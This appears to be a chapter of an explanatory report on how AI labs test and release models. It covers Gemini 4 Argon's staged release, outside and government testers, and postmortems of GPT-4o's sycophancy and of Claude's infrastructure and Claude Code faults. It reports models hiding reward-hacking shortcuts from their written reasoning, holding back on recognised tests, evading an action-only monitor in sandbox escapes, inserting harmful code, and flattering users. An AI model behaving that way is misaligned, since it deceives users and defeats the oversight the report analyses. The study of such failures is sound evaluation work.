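Google followed a similar sequence with Gemini 4 Argon over about two weeks. On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the public. Google first gave it to vetted security teams, without the usual guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the general release on 13 October. Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but many hospitals would need longer to install the updates.

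Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind of misuse, it includes tests by outsiders as well as Google's own. It also has sections on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Testers will underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or instructions, or if it recognises the test and holds back. Google considers the second possibility in its chapter on weapons. Google separately assessed which dangerous requests its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat them.

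According to the report, AI was automating some parts of Google's AI research but not significantly speeding it up from end to end. At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had announced Argon's general release, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect grew quickly or if they concern different kinds of work. Outsiders can't check because the evidence is inside the company.

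A training accident shows how easily a lab can lose sight of what its model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly tied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone who judged the model by reading its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

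Even without such an accident, models are becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

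This weakens the evidence behind release decisions, because labs search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test or is planning something harmful. A search that finds nothing proves less when the model writes down fewer of its plans. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Labs can still measure how well a model performs set tasks, but this reveals a dangerous ability only if the model is trying to succeed.

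### What outsiders can check

Outside testers usually have limited time and work with information the lab chooses to provide. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning, and ran a small number of tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid. It drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

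Outside testers may evaluate a different version of a model from the one that is released. METR (2026) wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, after testing what it elsewhere calls an early version. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If Anthropic trained the model further in those weeks, METR's results would be a less accurate description of the released version.

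A reviewer can also find faults in a lab's argument without testing the model. Google had argued in a published safety case that its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. Seven outside reviewers raised substantial new concerns that affected how much the safety case could cover (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They point out that developers who write their own safety cases have a conflict of interest and tend to look for evidence that confirms their view.

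Government testers sometimes get deeper access. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements with the labs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute versions of its models that don't refuse requests, unpublished details of its safeguards, and some of its internal monitor's reasoning. Testers can use a model that doesn't refuse to measure how dangerous the model is separately from how well its safeguards work. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

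Neither body can block a release. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The American body's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover access, testing and advice. The testers' influence depends on finding something that the lab wants to fix or would not want published. OpenAI reported in its own system card that the UK institute had found Astra attempting to slip harmful code into other people's software during the exercise, and the model went on sale.

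California law requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they don't have to wait for approval to release it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a company to restrict or recall a model and fine the company if it refuses. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit both sets of rules.

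The US government may also be able to restrict a model after its release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page from a software vendor, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, because of a government export-control directive. If that is accurate, the year's strongest official intervention came after release and did not depend on any pre-release test. Anthropic was working to restore access when the page was written, and it has since released two newer versions of Fable.

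### When a similar model is already public

A lab may argue that releasing a dangerous model is acceptable if it adds little to the risk from models already available. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's product, holding back the new model would prevent no harm and would deny everyone else its benefits. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) comes close to this reasoning when it describes threats in terms of the additional harm that a model's help would be expected to cause.

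OpenAI has written the argument into its policy. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on competitors.

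But small increases in risk accumulate, just as the fraud company lost five points of recall over ten releases that were each acceptable. Suppose three labs each release four models a year, and each model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model already public. After a year, the risk could be 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times what it was, although each lab could correctly say that each of its releases added little. This can happen without any coordination between the labs, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, whichever lab releases it.

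The argument also requires the other model to be equally available to an attacker. Mythos Preview existed in April, but criminals couldn't use it, so Anthropic couldn't use it to justify releasing Fable 5 without safeguards. Whether the rival can withdraw its model matters too. Once a company has published a model's weights, people will keep their copies. But if the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can strengthen its safeguards later, and a second lab that copied the earlier, weaker standard will have prolonged the danger.

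A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 did, so twelve small increases add up to one large one. But a model can be far more dangerous than the tools of 2021 and still add nothing to what an attacker can get today. The fraud company handled a similar problem by comparing each candidate with both the incumbent and January's model. A lab could also make two comparisons, using the fixed baseline to track the total danger and current public models to estimate what its release would change.

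Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its models together, so they should show whether risk is building up within that company. Detecting a build-up across the industry would require testing every lab's models against the same baseline, and the British and American institutes are in a better position to do that than any of the labs.

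## Why do bad updates pass the tests?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published three detailed accounts of changes that made their products worse. One update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Six separate faults, none of which involved retraining the model, degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Both companies had tests, but they relied heavily on users' complaints to find out what was wrong.

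### OpenAI's flattering update

A sycophantic model praises users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released one in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fuller report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company reviewed updates to GPT-4o at the time:

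| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence of how useful the model would be |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt | Evidence, partly a matter of taste |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
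| Tests for hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Evidence of whether users liked the model |

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In training with reward signals, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

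Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 10 and a team tries three new signals with a weight of 2 each. The main signal has 83% of the total weight if the team adds one of them, but 62.5% if it adds all three. If flattering answers start to score best once that share falls below 70%, each change passes its own test but the combination fails.

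In OpenAI's tests, the combined model's offline scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test partly measured users' immediate approval, which the new signal had also rewarded in training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on such a test, no matter how many users take part.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and its test results, and it went with the results. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints came in straight away. By Sunday the company saw that the model wasn't acceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

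*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account of the decision. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, then A/B tested those. Four employees said users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

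OpenAI's report says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both this and the account of a discussion on Slack could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if nobody had named the problem, but if a team had named it before the release, OpenAI also needed a way for that team to delay the launch long enough to check.

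The rollback didn't fix the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A test that compared HH only with GG would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT had drifted, just as the fraud company could miss a run of small losses by looking only at its latest model.

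OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on human judgement, even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI was using the new test by August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5's main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o a score of 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced that reward and the test results, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that grader scores well. In May, OpenAI had said that its research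 on emotional reliance on the chatbot wasn't yet part of the release process. It added an evaluation set for this in October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, Claude users reported intermittently poor answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic serves Claude on three makes of chip, each with its own software, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

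On 5 August the routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced traffic between servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while other users noticed nothing.

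A fault like this would barely change an average over all traffic. Suppose the right servers give a good answer 80% of the time and the wrong ones 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of good answers falls by 0.08 percentage points. To detect that drop reliably, a team would need to grade almost four million answers from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 300 answers from each. Teams usually break down their results by customer or type of request, but this fault would have shown up in a breakdown by server.

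Another fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. Engineers reversed the setting on 2 September and added a check for out-of-place characters to their release process.

The third took longer to understand. To write each token, the software finds the most likely candidates and picks one at random. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it also hid this one. In late August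 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the compiler bug. An engineer had told Shankar and colleagues that removing old corrections from a model's output was too risky.

The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

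In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting." One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a stray character may see the error when it runs the program, correct it and pass the test, though it takes longer and annoys the user. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

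When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Detailed user reports helped isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic has since written tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only prints the outputs instead of checking them. His criticism fits the dropped-token fault well, because a unit test could check that the fast method always keeps the token that an exact method ranks first. But the test would have to run on the real chips with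 many batch sizes, and it could still miss a bug that disappears when engineers turn on debugging tools. Unit tests would help less with the misrouted requests, which became much more common only after a later change to a different part of the system.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, six months after the report on the servers, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in the product built around the models. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

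On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Those results were apparently accurate, and Anthropic decided the trade was worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

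The fraud company sets its non-inferiority margin by working out what each missed fraud costs, but Anthropic had no estimate of the harm from a slightly worse program, so a better test would not have prevented this mistake. Anthropic could have estimated that harm, for instance by giving some users the medium setting and others the high one, then comparing how often they had to redo the work.

The next fault was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model has a record of why it made each change. On 26 March Anthropic released an update meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and made odd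 choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

This change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on the internal version. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

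Anthropic calls an old, idle session a "corner case". The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when the report appeared, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new sessions (Willison, 2026, in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). One heavy user's habits may not be typical, but Anthropic could count how often people return to a session after an hour. An automated test that finishes within minutes won't run the code that handles idle sessions unless it simulates the wait.

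The last fault was an instruction in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Evaluations showed no regressions over several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic released the instruction together with the new model on 16 April. Users had never tried Opus 4.7 without the limit, so they couldn't tell the prompt's effects from the model's. Anthropic also gave the instruction to two older models, although it was meant to correct a habit of the new one.

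While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. When a team runs many evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but the same drop on two models makes that less likely. Reliably detecting a drop of this size takes about 870 tasks, if 3% means three percentage points and adding the instruction changes the result on 10% of tasks.

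The complaints had begun weeks earlier. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's executives at first attributed them to deliberate changes the company had announced, and that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 3%, which is the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

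Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad suite of tests on each model for every prompt change. Changes that might make the product less capable would also get a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic also had two of its models review the code that had deleted the reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it was only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags sound code.

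### Why the tests missed these faults

| Fault | Part that changed | Days in use | Why testing didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Model weights | About 4 | No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled its testers |
| Misrouted requests | Routing | 30 to 44 | The tests did not cover routing on the live system |
| Out-of-place characters | Server settings | Up to 8 | No check looked for them |
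| Dropped tokens | Sampling code and compiler | About 10 to 18 | The fault was intermittent and the tests weren't sensitive enough |
| Lower reasoning effort | Default setting | 34 | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deleted reasoning | Software around the model | 15 | It needed an idle session, and other experiments hid it |
| Length limit | System prompt | 4 | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

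Six of the seven faults lay outside the model's weights, so a team that tested only the weights would have missed all six, even with a perfect evaluation suite. Staying on one version of a model wouldn't have protected customers either, because the server faults of 2025 also affected developers who used the models directly and whose version had not changed. These faults are a practical reason to use Alenezi's definition of a deployed system as a bundle, in which a new setting or prompt makes a new candidate.

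When a test was missing, the company could often have known in advance that it needed one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. If the company had listed which release test covered each rule, it would have seen that none covered sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the problem was known and measurable. Idle sessions are harder to think of as something to test, but usage logs would show that they occur.

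Interactions between changes are harder to test for. GPT-4o's training changes seem to have caused trouble only in combination, and Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. A team can't test every combination, because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, but it can test the complete version and then remove one change at a time, which takes 11 runs. Anthropic found the harmful line this way. The method works only if the tests measure the problem, so it would not have helped OpenAI in April.

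All three changes to Claude Code were meant to save time or tokens, and the approximate method behind the dropped tokens was also used for speed. Such savings are easy to measure because they appear on nearly every request, while the loss of quality appears on only some tasks and varies from run to run. A small test will tend to show a clear benefit and no significant harm, even when the harm outweighs the benefit, so changes like these need a non-inferiority test.

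### The failures nobody published

These reports exist because many people complained in public, so they can't show how often bad updates pass their tests. They leave out updates that the tests blocked, faults that engineers corrected quietly, and faults that nobody noticed. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o would read the same if the company's tests had stopped 99 bad updates for every one that got through.

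Published cases also tend to involve faults that users can see. Anyone can recognise Thai characters in an English sentence, and developers who use a coding agent all day soon sense when it gets worse. If the fraud company's new model misses more frauds, cardholders will dispute the charges weeks later without knowing that the model has changed. Teams with conventional models may have similar failures just as often but receive no complaints to prompt an investigation.

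The companies also decide how to describe their own mistakes. OpenAI's report conflicts with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about whether anyone raised sycophancy before the launch, and only the company's version was available for the first six months. Nearly all the evidence about what the tests showed for the six Claude faults comes from Anthropic.

### Should experts' unease block a release?

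OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, and the company now says it should have listened, but one correct warning doesn't show that such warnings are usually correct. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. Many programmers still thought Claude 3.7 was worse than the model before it, for example, but its problems were minor. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and nearly all the numbers looked good. Engineers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they trust those scores over a feeling.

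Suppose a company considers 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault that its tests miss. Its expert testers feel uneasy about four of those five, but also about 19 of the 95 good ones. If the company blocks every update that makes them uneasy, it stops four bad ones and 19 good ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a bad update does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

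When testers have doubts about a change to a chatbot's personality, delaying it is probably worth the risk of a false alarm. Few people suffer if a slightly friendlier version arrives a week late, while the sycophantic version encouraged some users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Delaying an urgent security fix could do more harm than the fault the testers suspect. A false alarm also does much less harm if the team pauses the update for a few days than if it abandons months of work, and a pause gives the team time to find out whether the testers have noticed something real.

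During the pause, the team can test the impression by showing testers 100 pairs of replies, one from each model in random order, and asking which is more flattering. If they pick the candidate's reply in 65 pairs, chance is a poor explanation, because two equally flattering models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they pick it in 52, their impression may be a reaction to an unfamiliar style. OpenAI could have run a comparison like this within days, especially if its staff were already discussing sycophancy by name.

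Human testers can miss problems too. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code throughout March and April, but they did not at first reproduce the problems that customers were reporting. Many of them were using a different build from the public one. Lambert suspects a similar gap at the leading labs generally, where people tend to use carefully written prompts or special versions that most customers never see. Testers can object only to problems they encounter, so giving them a veto would have done little to prevent misrouted requests or deleted reasoning.

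Experts may also object to a change that is good for users, and users may object even when experts approve. After OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating, outside psychiatrists found it safer than GPT-4o, but some users called it cold and said they had lost a friend. Neither group's first reaction reliably shows whether a model should be released. To decide how much weight to give testers' worries, a company needs to know how often they have worried about updates that turned out well, a figure missing from OpenAI's report. A company can find this out by recording every objection before the A/B results arrive, including those it overrules, and checking a few months later which ones were justified.
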